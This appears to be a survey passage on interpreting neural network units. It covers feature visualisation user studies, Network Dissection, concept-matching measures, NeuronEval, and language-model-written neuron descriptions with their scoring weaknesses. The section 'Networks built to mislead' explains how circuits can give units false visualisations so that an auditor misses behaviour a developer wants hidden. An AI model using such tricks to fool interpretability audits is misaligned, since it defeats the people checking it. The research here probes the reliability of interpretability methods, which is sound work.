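If a picture explains what a unit responds to, it should help people predict the unit's activation on new inputs. Borowski and colleagues tested this with Inception V1, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. They showed participants nine pictures that strongly activated a unit and nine that gave its lowest activations. These were either optimised pictures or natural photographs. Participants then chose which of two new photographs also activated the unit strongly.

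In the main comparison, ten people chose correctly in 82% of trials with optimised pictures and 92% with photographs. Their correct answers were also about 3.7 seconds faster with photographs. In a second experiment with 23 people, the gap was larger, at 72% against 91%, and experts and lay people did not differ significantly.

Photographs may have an unfair advantage as references when the test items are photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reasonably reply that people want explanations of how units behave on natural inputs, but participants could often succeed by matching the type of object without knowing which part of it mattered. In the earlier example, dog photographs would lead participants to the right choice whether the unit responded to eyes or to whole faces.

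Zimmermann and colleagues designed a test that makes this strategy less useful. They made two copies of a strongly activating photograph and covered a square of 90 × 90 pixels in each. In one copy the square lowered the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy with the higher activation. Each set of references went to 50 participants recruited online.

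| References | Choose between two photographs (Borowski and colleagues, first experiment) | Choose between two covered copies (Zimmermann and colleagues) |
|---|---|---|
| None | close to 50% | 60% |
| Optimised pictures | 82% | 67% |
| Natural photographs | 92% | 66–67% |

Mixing the two kinds of reference, or blurring everything in the photographs except the most important patch, gave about the same accuracy as either kind alone. Photographs had lost their earlier advantage, and neither kind was now better, even though the test concerned what optimised pictures should be good at. Always choosing the copy that hid less of the main object would have given 63% accuracy. The two researchers who designed the task did only slightly better than the online participants, so carelessness does not explain the low scores. The fixed square may explain some of the errors, since it could cover more or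 less than the feature that activated the unit.

### Networks built to mislead

Optimised pictures differ so much from photographs that a network can treat the two differently. In *Don't trust your eyes* (2023), Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues exploited this to give a unit a false visualisation. Their circuit needs a unit F that responds to feathers, a unit D that responds to donuts, and a small classifier E that outputs 1 for photographs and 0 for pictures from the optimisation process. With a large constant k, one can write it as

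B = ReLU(D − kE)

C = ReLU(F − k(1 − E))

A = B + C

Let D = 2, F = 5 and k = 100. For a photograph, E = 1, so B = 0 and A = F = 5. During activation maximisation, E = 0, so C = 0 and A = D = 2. Unit A therefore responds to feathers in every photograph, but gradient ascent produces an image of a donut.

Geirhos and colleagues added such circuits to the whole last layer of Inception V1 and could give its units each other's visualisations, or a picture of the Mona Lisa. Accuracy on ImageNet fell only from 69.1% to 68.7%. They also found a method that needs no classifier. Optimised pictures usually drive units well above the activations that photographs cause, so the researchers added units that stay at zero for all photographs and take over only at these extreme levels. This gave all 512 units in a layer of another network nearly identical visualisations without changing its accuracy. An auditor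 who relied on feature visualisations could therefore miss behaviour that a developer wanted to hide.

Ordinary networks contain no such traps, but they may still process optimised pictures differently from photographs. To check, Geirhos and colleagues made visualisations for the classes of an unmodified Inception V1 and compared the activations they caused in every layer with those caused by photographs. On their scale, 1 is the similarity between two photographs of the same class and 0 is the similarity between photographs of different classes. The similarity between a visualisation and photographs of its own class was roughly 0 for about the first two thirds of the layers and rose only in the last third.

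They conclude that feature visualisations do not explain how networks process natural images. This conclusion is broader than their test, which covered only one visualisation method and only output units. A line drawing of a cat lacks the texture and colour of a photograph, but it may still show correctly what makes something a cat. The result is stronger evidence against feature visualisations in the middle layers, where we would expect a picture of a cat to activate units for parts of a cat.

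Geirhos and colleagues' mathematical argument applies to any method that shows only a unit's highest and lowest points. For example, if both inputs lie between 0 and 1, the functions 0.9x₁ + 0.1x₂ and 0.1x₁ + 0.9x₂ both have their minimum of 0 at (0, 0) and their maximum of 1 at (1, 1), so their visualisations are identical. But at (1, 0), the first function gives 0.9 and the second gives 0.1. For neural networks in general, Geirhos and colleagues prove that knowing the two extreme inputs and their activations cannot guarantee a better prediction than always guessing the midpoint.

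How much you can learn about a unit's weights from the input that activates it most depends on which inputs the search allows. If the search covers all inputs of length 1, and the unit is linear and has no bias, the weights equal the best input multiplied by its activation. For example, if the best input is about (0.71, −0.71) and its activation is about 1.41, the weights are (1, −1). This isn't guaranteed for a deep network's units, because they aren't linear.

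Geirhos and colleagues recommend using feature visualisations to form hypotheses, not to confirm them, and always combining the visualisations with dataset examples. They also propose their similarity test as a minimum requirement for new visualisation methods, and suggest building networks whose structure makes visualisations more reliable. They cite work showing that someone can manipulate dataset examples too, so these are not a complete safeguard.

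### One unit, several apparent meanings

Top examples can mislead even when nobody has manipulated anything. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) looked at the sentences that most strongly activated units in the last layer of the language model BERT. For unit 221, the top questions from the website Quora were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In novels, they described people taking objects out of coats, pockets and briefcases. Each set suggested a clear concept, but the three concepts have little in common.

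To find out how common this was, the researchers examined sets of ten sentences from four datasets. Two annotators looked for a pattern in each set, without knowing whether its sentences were top examples or chosen at random.

| Source of the ten sentences | Sets examined | Both annotators found a pattern |
|---|---|---|
| Top examples for a unit | 25 | 80% |
| Top examples for a random direction | 33 | 82% |
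| Random sentences | 29 | 14% |

A random direction here is a sum of all the units with random weights. Such sums produced patterns as often as single units did, so a clear pattern among a unit's top examples is not evidence that the unit has a special role. Across the four datasets, annotators found an average of 2.5 different patterns per unit.

The two-input unit's average input at output 1 also changes, from (1, 0) to (0, −1), when the two inputs swap roles in the data, even though its weights stay the same.

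Bolukbasi and colleagues propose three causes of this in BERT. First, each dataset covers only a narrow part of the language, and a simple classifier could identify which dataset a sentence came from using BERT's activations. Second, BERT gives similar sentences similar activations, so if one question about a song activates a unit strongly, similar questions probably do too, even if the unit has no particular connection to songs. Third, some annotators saw patterns much more readily than others.

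Their remedy is to test a description on several datasets. They did this for individual words by dividing each dataset's sentences into five groups, from the lowest to the highest activation of a unit, and checking whether a word's frequency rose or fell steadily across the groups. Within a single dataset, this happened for 23% to 30% of unit-word pairs. Only about 1.6% of pairs had a trend in the same direction in all four datasets. That is far more than chance would produce, so some units have a stable relation to particular words, but most relations found in one dataset did not hold in all the others.

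### Units that respond when something is missing

Some units have a high activation because a concept is absent, and top examples are particularly bad at showing this. Hesse, Schaub-Meyer and colleagues (2026), in *What is Missing?*, say that a unit encodes the absence of a concept if adding the concept to an input lowers the unit's activation. Such a unit needs a negative weight from an earlier unit that detects the concept, and another source of positive input:

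a = max(0, p − q)

Here q is the activation of the unit that detects the concept, and p may come from another concept, an average over the previous layer, or a bias. If p = 3, the resulting activation is 3 when the concept is absent and 1 when q = 2.

To test this, the researchers trained a small network to recognise whether a picture contained a green pixel. Every picture also had 8 to 12 pixels of other colours, regardless of its class. The output for "no green pixel" had a positive weight for red and blue and a negative weight for green. Its top examples therefore showed red and blue pixels, which were unrelated to the class, and a viewer could not tell from these examples that green was important. Activation maximisation has the same problem, because it removes whatever lowers the activation.

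The proposed fix is to look for inputs that minimise the unit's weighted sum before ReLU. The sum is measured before ReLU because an irrelevant input and a strongly suppressing one can both give zero after it. In the example, the minimising input shows the green pixel. Another option is to compute attributions for a class on inputs from other classes. On a picture with a green pixel, that pixel gets a negative attribution for "no green pixel".

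Olah and colleagues had already tried minimising a unit's activation in 2017. Participants in the study by Borowski and colleagues predicted activations better when they saw low-activation pictures as well as high-activation ones. Hesse and colleagues add the argument that a description of a unit is incomplete without minimisation.

They then looked for absence in classifiers trained on ImageNet. For each unit in a late layer, they took the 100 photographs that activated it most and pasted a 48 × 48 pixel patch into a corner. The table shows the average activation afterwards.

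| Network | No patch | Least activating patch | Random patch | Most activating patch |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-19 | 2.98 | 0.94 | 2.68 | 3.88 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.18 | 0.03 | 0.16 | 0.25 |
| ViT-B/16 (vision transformer) | −0.14 | −0.24 | −0.18 | −0.17 |

By this test, all 512 units in VGG-19, 2,036 of 2,048 in ResNet-50 and 615 of 768 in the vision transformer encoded absences. These counts are probably too high. In the two convolutional networks, a unit's activation is an average over all positions, including negative values, so a patch chosen for its very negative values lowers the average even if the unit's response to the rest of the photograph is unchanged.

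An experiment on ResNet-50 better shows how much absence affects predictions. The researchers found the unit most important to each prediction and pasted eight of its least activating patches into the photograph. This changed the predicted class in 84% of photographs, compared with 8% for random patches. But such patches can also add evidence for another class. When the researchers allowed the patches only to lower activations, the class changed in 8.2% of photographs, compared with 3.5% for random patches. Lowering activations therefore has a measurable effect, but most of the changes depended on evidence the patches added.

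Missing concepts can also matter when correcting a network. Hesse and colleagues trained classifiers on photographs of skin lesions in which every benign lesion appeared with a colourful patch and no malignant one did. A common correction penalises the patch's attributions for the correct class, "benign". The corrected network still treated a missing patch as evidence of malignancy, so it recognised only 17% of malignant lesions when the researchers added patches to them. Also penalising the patch's attributions for "malignant" raised this to 43%. On photographs without patches, it raised average accuracy from 77% to 81%, the same as for a network trained without the bias.

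## Matching a unit to labelled concepts

When Bolukbasi and colleagues asked people to find patterns in a unit's top examples, the answers depended on both the dataset and the annotator. Another approach starts with pictures in which people have already labelled many concepts, and calculates which concept best matches the places where the unit is active. *Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) does this with a procedure that can label every convolutional unit of a network automatically.

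### Network Dissection

The probe dataset, Broden, merges five image collections and covers 1,197 concepts, including objects, object parts, materials and colours. Most labels apply to individual pixels, while scene and texture labels apply to whole pictures. A pixel can have several labels, so a black pixel on a cat's leg is labelled "cat", "leg" and "black".

For each unit, the procedure has five steps:

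1. Run the network on every picture and record the unit's activation map.
2. Find the threshold T that the unit exceeds at only 0.5% of all positions in the dataset.
3. Enlarge each map to the size of its picture and mark the pixels where the activation is above T. Call this region M(x).
4. For each concept c, compare M(x) with the region L_c(x) that carries the label c, adding up pixels over all pictures x with labels of that kind:

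   IoU_c = Σ |M(x) ∩ L_c(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L_c(x)|

5. Give the unit the concept with the highest score, provided the score is above 0.04.

IoU stands for "intersection over union". If a unit is active on 50 pixels, a concept covers 60, and 10 pixels are in both, the union has 100 pixels and the IoU is 10/100 = 0.1.

The cutoff of 0.04 is low. Changing it affects how many units get a label but, according to Bau and colleagues, not how networks rank by their number of labelled units.

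In 2020, Bau and colleagues applied a newer version of the method to the scene classifier described at the beginning. A trained segmentation model marked the regions for 1,825 concepts, so people no longer had to label the probe pictures by hand. The threshold was the top 1% of activations. Unit 150 received the label "airplane" with an IoU of 0.09. If its active region and the airplanes had the same total area, only about a sixth of each would lie inside the other. Yet this unit separated airplanes from other things fairly well on ImageNet, so a low IoU does not mean that a unit is a poor detector. The score also depends on a concept's size. A unit that is active on 1% of pixels cannot reach 0.04 for a concept that covers more than a quarter of them, even if it never responds to anything else.

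The 512 units in the last convolutional layer matched 93 distinct concepts: 51 objects, 22 parts, 12 materials and 8 colours. Some concepts matched several units, so more than 93 units (18%) had a match.

### Human ratings and rotated layers

*Interpreting Deep Visual Representations via Network Dissection* (Zhou, Bau and colleagues, 2017) compared the automatic labels with labels written by people, using AlexNet, an older image classifier, trained on scenes. For each unit, raters saw 15 pictures with the unit's most active regions highlighted. They judged whether a label described most of the highlighted regions, without knowing where the label came from. The test covered only units for which people had already found a valid description.

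| Convolutional layer | Units with a valid human description | Human labels accepted | Automatic labels accepted |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 57 of 96 | 82% | 37% |
| 2 | 126 of 256 | 76% | 56% |
| 3 | 247 of 384 | 83% | 54% |
| 4 | 258 of 384 | 82% | 59% |
| 5 | 194 of 256 | 91% | 71% |

By these figures, the automatic label was acceptable for about 138 of the 256 units in the last layer (54%), but for only about 21 of the 96 in the first (22%). Some mismatches were close. For example, one unit that people described as "horizontal lines" received the label "crosswalk".

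In a second experiment, Bau and colleagues tested whether single units match more concepts than random combinations of units do. They multiplied the activations of AlexNet's last convolutional layer by a random rotation matrix Q, so that each new "unit" was a mixture of all 256 old ones. This loses no information, because the next layer can undo it by multiplying by Qᵀ. However, the number of distinct concepts that matched a unit fell by 80%. Bolukbasi and colleagues, by contrast, found that random combinations of BERT's units seemed as meaningful as the units themselves.

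So in AlexNet, individual units match concepts much better than random mixtures do. The two results concern different kinds of network, but part of the disagreement may come from relying on top examples. Zhou and colleagues show a random mixture whose top pictures consistently contain heads, but its IoU with "head" over the whole dataset is lower than the best single unit's.

A unit's label can become outdated when training continues. After Zhou and colleagues retrained an object classifier to recognise scenes, 139 of 256 units still matched the same concept. One of the others had switched from white dogs to waterfalls.

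### Formulas, captions and knowledge bases

A unit that responds to both lakes and rivers gets a mediocre score for either concept alone. *Compositional Explanations of Neurons* (2020) therefore also considers logical formulas built with AND, OR and NOT, such as "lake OR river", and chooses the one with the highest IoU.

With 1,197 concepts and three ways to connect them, there are about 15.4 billion formulas of up to three concepts, too many to try them all. Programs usually use beam search, which keeps the best few formulas, extends each by one concept and repeats. As *Guaranteed Optimal Compositional Explanations for Neurons* (2025) points out, this does not guarantee the best formula. Suppose a unit responds only to flying birds. Of the pictures, 1,000 show birds, 1,000 show something flying and 100 show both. Counting pictures instead of pixels, "bird" and "flying" each have an IoU of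 0.1, while "bird AND flying" has an IoU of 1. If enough other concepts score above 0.1, the search discards both before it can combine them.

Allowing longer formulas cannot lower the best IoU, because the shorter ones are still allowed. A higher IoU on the pictures used for the search is therefore weak evidence that a longer formula describes the unit better, and testing it on new pictures gives better evidence.

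These formulas also describe only a unit's highest activations. La Rosa, Gilpin and Capobianco (2023), in *Towards a fuller understanding of neurons with Clustered Compositional Explanations*, divide a unit's activations into several ranges and search for a formula to describe each one.

All these methods need pictures with labelled regions. They are also mainly suitable for convolutional units, as *CoSy* (2024) notes of the formula search. CLIP-Dissect (2023) avoids both restrictions. It uses CLIP, a model trained to match pictures with captions, to estimate how well each word on a list fits each whole picture. It then looks for the word whose estimates best match the unit's activations. The list is easy to change because the pictures need no labels, but CLIP's mistakes about the pictures can lead to the wrong label for a unit.

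In *Explaining Deep Learning Hidden Neuron Activations using Concept Induction*, Dalal, Sarker and colleagues (2023) use a hierarchy of about two million classes from Wikipedia. They divide the probe pictures into a positive set, which activates the unit, and a negative set, which does not. In one version, a picture is positive if its activation is at least half of the unit's maximum. A program then searches for descriptions, such as "contains a table and a bed", that fit the positive pictures but not the negative ones. It ranks them by coverage, the share of all pictures that a description places in the correct set.

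Dalal and colleagues tried this on 29 units of a network that distinguished ten kinds of scene, including bedrooms, kitchens and streets. For unit 5, the 50 best descriptions were reduced to 15 words, among them "ceiling", "chair", "floor", "lamp", "table" and "window". These things usually appear together in furnished rooms, so the list alone doesn't show which of them activate the unit. They therefore searched Google for pictures of each word and recorded the unit's activations on the results. This check is somewhat imprecise because they used whatever the search returned, which for "edifice" was pictures of a watch with that name.

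### Linear explanations and the rest of a unit's activations

Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect focus on a unit's highest activations. Oikarinen and Weng (2024), in *Linear Explanations for Individual Neurons*, measured how much of a unit's effect on the network this focus leaves out. They set units in ResNet-50, an ImageNet classifier, to zero one at a time and recorded how much accuracy and loss (the error that training minimises) changed on each validation picture, counting both improvement and worsening. They then ranked the pictures by the unit's activation and calculated the share of the total change that came from the highest-ranked ones.

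| Pictures with the highest activations | Share of effect, first layer | Share of effect, last group of layers | Share of effect, all units |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.03% (15 pictures) | 0.05% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| Top 0.2% (100 pictures) | 0.3% | 2.0% | 1.5% |
| Top 2% | 2.7% | 13.6% | 10.2% |
| Top 10% | 12.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% |
| Top 50% | 55.2% | 84.6% | 77.5% |

CLIP-Dissect uses the top 100 pictures. Each has about eight times the effect of an average picture, but there are so few that together they account for only 1.5% of the total.

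The measure probably overstates the importance of low activations. If a unit's activation is between 5 and 6 on every picture, setting it to zero disrupts the network on all of them, even though the constant 5 does not distinguish one picture from another. Replacing the activation with its average would remove this part of the effect.

Low activations can still correspond to a different concept. For example, unit 136 in the last group of layers activates strongly for snow and skiing and more weakly for dog-like animals.

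Oikarinen and Weng therefore describe a unit as a weighted sum of concepts:

a(x) ≈ w₁P(c₁|x) + … + w_mP(c_m|x)

Here P(c|x) is the probability that picture x contains concept c. This probability comes from either labels or SigLIP, a model similar to CLIP. Suppose a unit's activation is 2 for dogs, 1 for other pets and 0 for everything else. The description "1 × dog + 1 × pet" reproduces all three values, whereas a true-or-false formula cannot represent the difference between 1 and 2.

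The method finds the weights by fitting a regression on all the pictures in its training split, then selects at most ten concepts, adding one only if it improves the prediction enough. Oikarinen and Weng tested the descriptions by replacing a unit's real activations with those predicted from its description. Their descriptions scored more than three times as high as those from earlier methods. But the comparison favours linear explanations, because they can use ten concepts while Network Dissection and CLIP-Dissect use only one.

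### Dog, animal or poodle

Suppose a unit is active on 100 of 10,000 pictures. "Animal" is true of 2,000 pictures, including all 100, and "dog" is true of 100, of which 90 overlap with the unit's. "Poodle" is true of only 10 pictures, all among the 100. Which word describes the unit best depends on how one measures the match:

| Measure | What it measures | Animal | Dog | Poodle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
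| Recall | share of active pictures that show the concept | 100% | 90% | 10% |
| Precision | share of the concept's pictures that activate the unit | 5% | 90% | 100% |
| Accuracy | share of all pictures where concept and unit agree | 81% | 99.8% | 99.1% |
| IoU | overlap divided by union | 0.05 | 0.82 | 0.10 |
| Correlation | how closely concept and activation vary together | 0.20 | 0.90 | 0.31 |

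Recall is highest for "animal", which is too general, and precision is highest for "poodle", which is too specific. IoU and correlation clearly identify "dog". Accuracy also ranks "dog" first, but only because the alternatives are bad. Most pictures neither show a dog nor activate the unit, so even a concept that applies to no picture is 99% accurate.

The choice matters in practice because the common way to test a description is to show people the pictures that activate a unit most and ask whether the description fits them. This measures recall. In the example, raters shown the 100 active pictures would accept "animal" every time. Recall is easier to measure because someone has to label only 100 pictures instead of 10,000.

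### The NeuronEval tests

Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, brought 19 existing evaluation methods into one framework, NeuronEval. Each method compares two lists of numbers, the unit's activations and the values that indicate whether the concept is present. Methods differ in four respects:

- the measure, such as recall or IoU
- the source of the concept values, such as dataset labels, human raters or another model
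- whether there is one value per picture, pixel or token
- the probe dataset

Network Dissection, for example, uses IoU, dataset labels and pixels. Dalal and colleagues' coverage score is simply accuracy.

The framework makes it possible to test the measures themselves. The *Missing Labels Test* starts with a correct description and randomly removes half of its positive labels, as if the description had become too specific. The *Extra Labels Test* doubles the number of positive labels by adding random ones, as if the description had become too general. A good measure should give the altered labels a lower score. Oikarinen and colleagues rescaled every measure to run from 0 to 1. To pass, a measure's score had to fall by more than 0.001 in over 90% of cases in both tests, on real units and on simulated units that matched a concept perfectly.

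They tested 18 measures. The table shows how often the score fell for real units in vision and language models.

| Measure | Missing labels | Extra labels | Overall result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation | 99.4% | 99.9% | passed |
| Cosine similarity | 99.5% | 99.3% | passed |
| Area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) | 95.6% | 99.5% | passed |
| F1-score | 93.7% | 99.8% | passed |
| IoU | 93.6% | 99.8% | passed |
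| Recall | 98.7% | 0.0% | failed |
| Precision | 45.7% | 99.8% | failed |
| Area under the ROC curve (AUC) | 95.0% | 59.2% | failed |
| Difference in mean activation with and without the concept | 59.8% | 99.3% | failed |
| Accuracy | 23.8% | 70.4% | failed |
| Correlation on top and random examples | 87.8% | 60.3% | failed |
| CLIP-Dissect's measure | 95.9% | 58.8% | inconclusive |

Most failures occur because the concept is rare. If a unit perfectly matches a concept that is true of one input in 10,000, doubling the number of inputs labelled with the concept lowers accuracy by only 0.0001. The same change lowers IoU from 1 to 0.5, however rare the concept is.

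A concept's score should fall when false labels are added. Correlation passes this test when calculated on all inputs, but fails on a mixture of top-activating and random inputs, which researchers sometimes use to reduce labelling. Oikarinen and colleagues took 25 inputs from the top 0.2% of activations and 25 at random. For a concept that is true of 1% of inputs, doubling the labels adds false ones to about another 1%. The chance that at least one of the 25 random inputs has a false label is only about 22%, so the score usually stays the same. In their simulation, it fell in 22.6% of cases.

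CLIP-Dissect's measure is inconclusive because it depends on a setting, λ. It adds up the logarithm of the concept's probability over the pictures that activate the unit most, then subtracts λ times the logarithm of the concept's average probability over all pictures. The subtracted term penalises concepts that are common across all pictures. In the dog example, suppose CLIP gives a probability of 1 to pictures that show a concept and 0.01 to the rest. "Dog" then scores higher than "animal" only if λ is above about 0.2.

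These tests use random labels, whereas a real description that is too general adds labels systematically. Oikarinen and colleagues tested the systematic case on an ImageNet classifier by replacing a concept with its actual broader category in one test and with a narrower one in the other. The same measures passed the 90% threshold.

A measure that passes the label tests may still be unreliable in other ways. Another experiment used units whose correct concept was known to test how consistently each measure ranked correct descriptions above wrong ones. Correlation scored highest, at 0.88 out of 1, followed by cosine similarity at 0.87. IoU scored 0.81, barely more than precision at 0.80, although precision had failed the label tests. Most of the units in this experiment were output units, which may behave differently from hidden ones.

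Cosine similarity also has a weakness that the label tests do not detect. Adding 1 to every activation in a bird classifier's concept units reduced cosine similarity's ability to pick the correct description almost to zero. The added constant makes every unit look similar to concepts that are almost always present. Correlation subtracts the average first, so its results did not change.

Testing descriptions on generated pictures poses a different problem. The test treats pictures generated from the word "dog" as positive and an existing set of pictures as negative, so any pictures of dogs in that set are missing their label. A measure that ignores missing labels is convenient here, but it cannot detect a description that is too specific. Oikarinen and colleagues suggest using generated pictures only to estimate precision, estimating recall from existing pictures, and combining the two into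 an F1-score.

### Concepts that are not on the list

Even a good measure can only match a unit to a concept on the list. Bau and colleagues warn that a unit that matches a concept missing from Broden will get a low score, which would make an understandable unit look meaningless.

A unit can also get the wrong label. Suppose a unit responds only to huskies, the list contains "dog" but not "husky", and a tenth of the dog pictures show huskies. If we calculate IoU by counting pictures, it is 0.1 for "dog". That is above the cutoff of 0.04, so the unit is labelled a "dog" detector. A label can also be too narrow. Among the units that best matched a concept in the classifier GoogLeNet, Bau and colleagues found one that responded to horses as well as dogs, and another that responded to white ellipsoids as well as jets.

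Longer lists reduce this problem, and newer methods make them easier to produce. In *Open Vocabulary Compositional Explanations for Neuron Alignment* (2025), a model marks the regions for each concept, so users can look at the first results, add or remove concepts and run the search again. But someone still has to think of the missing concept, and some units respond to visual patterns that have no name. A longer list also contains more concepts that match a unit by chance, so it is more important to test the chosen label on pictures the search did not use.

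## Describing a unit in words with language models

A language model can write a description of a unit without a preset list of concepts to choose from. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) used GPT-4 to describe all 307,200 units of GPT-2 XL, an older language model. They tested the descriptions by measuring how well GPT-4 could predict a unit's activations from its description alone.

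### From top examples to a score

The procedure has three steps:

1. GPT-4 receives text excerpts that strongly activate the unit, with the activation at each token on a scale from 0 to 10. It writes a short description, for example that the unit responds to movies, characters and entertainment.
2. GPT-4 then acts as a simulator. It receives only the description and some excerpts without activations, and predicts the activation at every token.
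3. The score is the correlation between the predicted activations â and the real activations a over all tokens:

   r = Cov(a, â) / (σ_a σ_â)

Suppose a unit's activations on five tokens are 0, 0, 8, 0 and 2. A simulator that predicts 0, 0, 10, 0 and 0 scores 0.97. If it also predicts 10 for the last token, the score falls to 0.79. Multiplying all the predictions by the same positive number doesn't change the score.

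Most descriptions scored poorly. Feldhus and Kopf (2025), in *Interpreting Language Models Through Concept Descriptions*, report that only about 1,000 of the 307,200 units had descriptions that scored at least 0.8. OpenAI's *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, a shorter post about the same work, lists several ways to raise the scores. One was to have GPT-4 propose possible counterexamples and then revise the description based on the unit's activations on them. Larger models also wrote better descriptions, though GPT-4 still did worse than people. According to the news site The Decoder, the method worked less well when the model being explained was larger.

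These results and both models are long outdated, but most later systems still use the procedure with one step changed.

### What a score of 0.8 guarantees

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, tested 300 of the best descriptions, all with scores of at least 0.8. By their count, about 1,700 units reached this score, still less than 1%. For each description, GPT-3.5 listed 20 words or phrases that fit it and put them into sentences, and the researchers recorded whether the unit activated. They also searched a large body of text for passages that activated the unit and had GPT-3.5 judge whether these fit the description.

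On average, the unit activated on 64% of the phrases that fit its description (precision), and 50% of the passages that activated it fit the description (recall). The F1-score was 0.56, compared with 0.00 when the researchers paired descriptions with random units. So the descriptions contain information about their units, but also many errors. A unit for "days of the week" responded to "Wednesday" but not to "Thursday", and a unit for colour words responded to "violet" and "pink" but not to "magenta".

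The original score misses such errors because it uses only ten excerpts, five with top activations and five chosen at random. For example, if a unit activates only on "2000" and one excerpt in a thousand contains "2001", the description "the years 2000 and 2001" will almost always get a perfect score. NeuronEval's tests showed this weakness in correlations on top and random examples.

Huang and colleagues' test may be too strict in counting any positive activation, however weak, because GPT-4 wrote its descriptions from strong ones. That could explain some of the low recall, but it makes the missing response to "Thursday" more surprising, since even a weak activation would have counted.

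They also tested whether the model uses a unit in the way its description suggests. To test a unit described as representing years, one can run GPT-2 XL on "The year after 2023 is", replace the unit's activation with its value from a prompt about 1990, and check whether the answer becomes 1991. They found no evidence that the units carried the concepts from the prompt to the answer. But a unit passes this test only if replacing its activation alone changes the answer, so a unit that contributes a little alongside many others would fail.

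Another of their results suggests that the concepts are indeed spread over many units. A linear classifier that used the 16 units with the most similar descriptions reached an F1-score of 0.73, compared with 0.69 for 16 random units from a layer.

### High scores without reading the description

Newer systems also use two yes-or-no tests. In *detection*, a language model judges whether an excerpt contains what the description mentions. In *fuzzing*, the model sees an excerpt with some tokens marked and judges whether those tokens fit the description. Researchers mostly apply these tests to sparse autoencoder features, which are combinations of a layer's units that a second network learns.

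Chen (2026), in *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, showed that simple rules can beat language models on these tests without using the description at all:

| Test | Rule | Rule's score | Language models' score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, 500 features of GPT-2 small | answer "yes" if the middle token carries a mark | 0.979 | 0.838 |
| Fuzzing, same features | answer "yes" unless the number of marks is the one used for non-activating excerpts | 0.969 | 0.838 |
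| Simulation, 400 units of GPT-2 XL | predict 1 for the first five excerpts and 0 for the rest | 0.227 | 0.160 |

The fuzzing scores are balanced accuracies, so guessing gives 0.5. The simulation scores are correlations. The fuzzing data came from Neuronpedia, a website that stores descriptions of features and their test results. The excerpts are 17 tokens long, and in 91.3% of the activating ones the activation peaks at the middle token. The marks therefore nearly always include the middle token in activating excerpts, but almost never in the others.

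Neuronpedia does not store the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the program's code. If the marks in non-activating excerpts were instead at random positions, the middle-token rule would score 0.880, still above the language models' scores.

The simulation rule works because OpenAI's files list each unit's five top excerpts first. GPT-4 did not see this order and could not have exploited it. The rule nevertheless reveals a problem with the score, which mixes two abilities: predicting which excerpts activate the unit, and predicting which tokens do so within an excerpt. Chen separates them as

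r = r_w √(1 − η²) √(1 − η̂²) + r_b η η̂

Here r_w is the correlation within excerpts and r_b is the correlation between the excerpts' averages. η² is the share of the variance in real activations that comes from differences between excerpts, and η̂² is the same share for the predictions. A simulator that gives every token in an excerpt the same value has η̂ = 1, so the first term disappears and its score is r_b η. If that value were always the excerpt's true average activation, r_b would be 1 and the score would be η, which averages 0.288 for the GPT-2 XL units, compared with GPT-4's score of 0.160.

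None of this proves that language models take the shortcut, since they still answered "yes" for 9 or 10 of the 11 activating excerpts whose middle token had no mark. The risk is greater for simulators trained on such data. A small network that Chen trained on the excerpts without descriptions reached 83% of the score of the same network trained with descriptions.

Chen then took excerpts from ordinary web text, so that the peak activation could fall anywhere, and scored 49 features. Jev, a commercial model that chooses between fixed answers, reached a correlation of 0.331 with the real descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model much smaller than GPT-4, reached 0.194 and 0.019. The best rule based on position alone scored 0.015. A simulation score can therefore reflect the description's content, provided the peak cannot be guessed from position alone.

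### How much a score depends on the pipeline

Even without shortcuts, the same feature can get very different scores. van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026), in *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, changed one part of the scoring pipeline at a time and measured how consistently each feature scored. Their measure is the share of the variance that comes from stable differences between features:

ICC = σ²_between / (σ²_between + σ²_within)

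A value of 1 means every feature keeps its score. A value near 0 means a feature's score under one condition is almost no help in predicting its score under another. The results below are for about 250 features of Pythia-160M, a small language model. Purity, the fourth test, ranks excerpts by activation and measures whether those at the top fit the description.

| What changed | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
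|---|---|---|---|---|
| Collection of texts | 0.03 | 0.15 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| Random draw of activating excerpts | −0.02 | 0.18 | 0.35 | −0.01 |
| Model that writes the description | 0.57 | 0.75 | 0.30 | 0.48 |
| Wording of the description | 0.86 | 0.82 | 0.24 | 0.65 |

The random draw alone accounted for 59% of the variance in simulation scores, while the type of sparse autoencoder, which these scores are often used to compare, accounted for less than 7%. Rewording a description without changing its meaning also changed its fuzzing scores.

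Specialisation is unlikely to explain all of the instability. A feature may legitimately score differently on web pages and computer code, but the ten best features also overlapped less than expected by chance between the Pile and C4, which are both general collections of text.

Chen's rankings were much more stable. With the descriptions held fixed, Jev's scores on Neuronpedia's excerpts and on ordinary text had a rank correlation of 0.73. The two studies used different features, models and scorers, so it is unclear which result is more typical.

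Simulation and detection remain useful with some precautions:

- The test excerpts should come from ordinary text, with the activation peak at a random position, and should not include any that the explaining model has seen. In one public program, 10 of every 50 test excerpts had already been used to write the description.
- A score means little without two comparisons, one with shuffled descriptions and one with the best rule that ignores the description. For simulation, r_w should appear next to the overall correlation.
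- Rare phrases that fit the description should be part of the test, as in Huang and colleagues' study. Otherwise a description that is too broad can pass.
- Researchers should repeat the test with several random draws before they rank individual units or compare networks.

Fuzzing is hard to defend as the only test. Chen worked out a way to remove the shortcut, by marking non-activating excerpts in the same pattern as activating ones, but did not build a test that does this. Such a test might not solve the problem with rewording.

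### Several descriptions for one unit

A single description cannot cover a polysemantic unit well. *NeuronScope* (Liu, Miao and colleagues, 2026) therefore splits the description into parts. GPT-4o first lists everything that might explain the top excerpts, then breaks the list into single conditions. A clustering program groups conditions with similar meanings, and one description represents each group. GPT-4o then writes eight new versions of each description and keeps the one with the highest simulation score, repeating this for up to five rounds.

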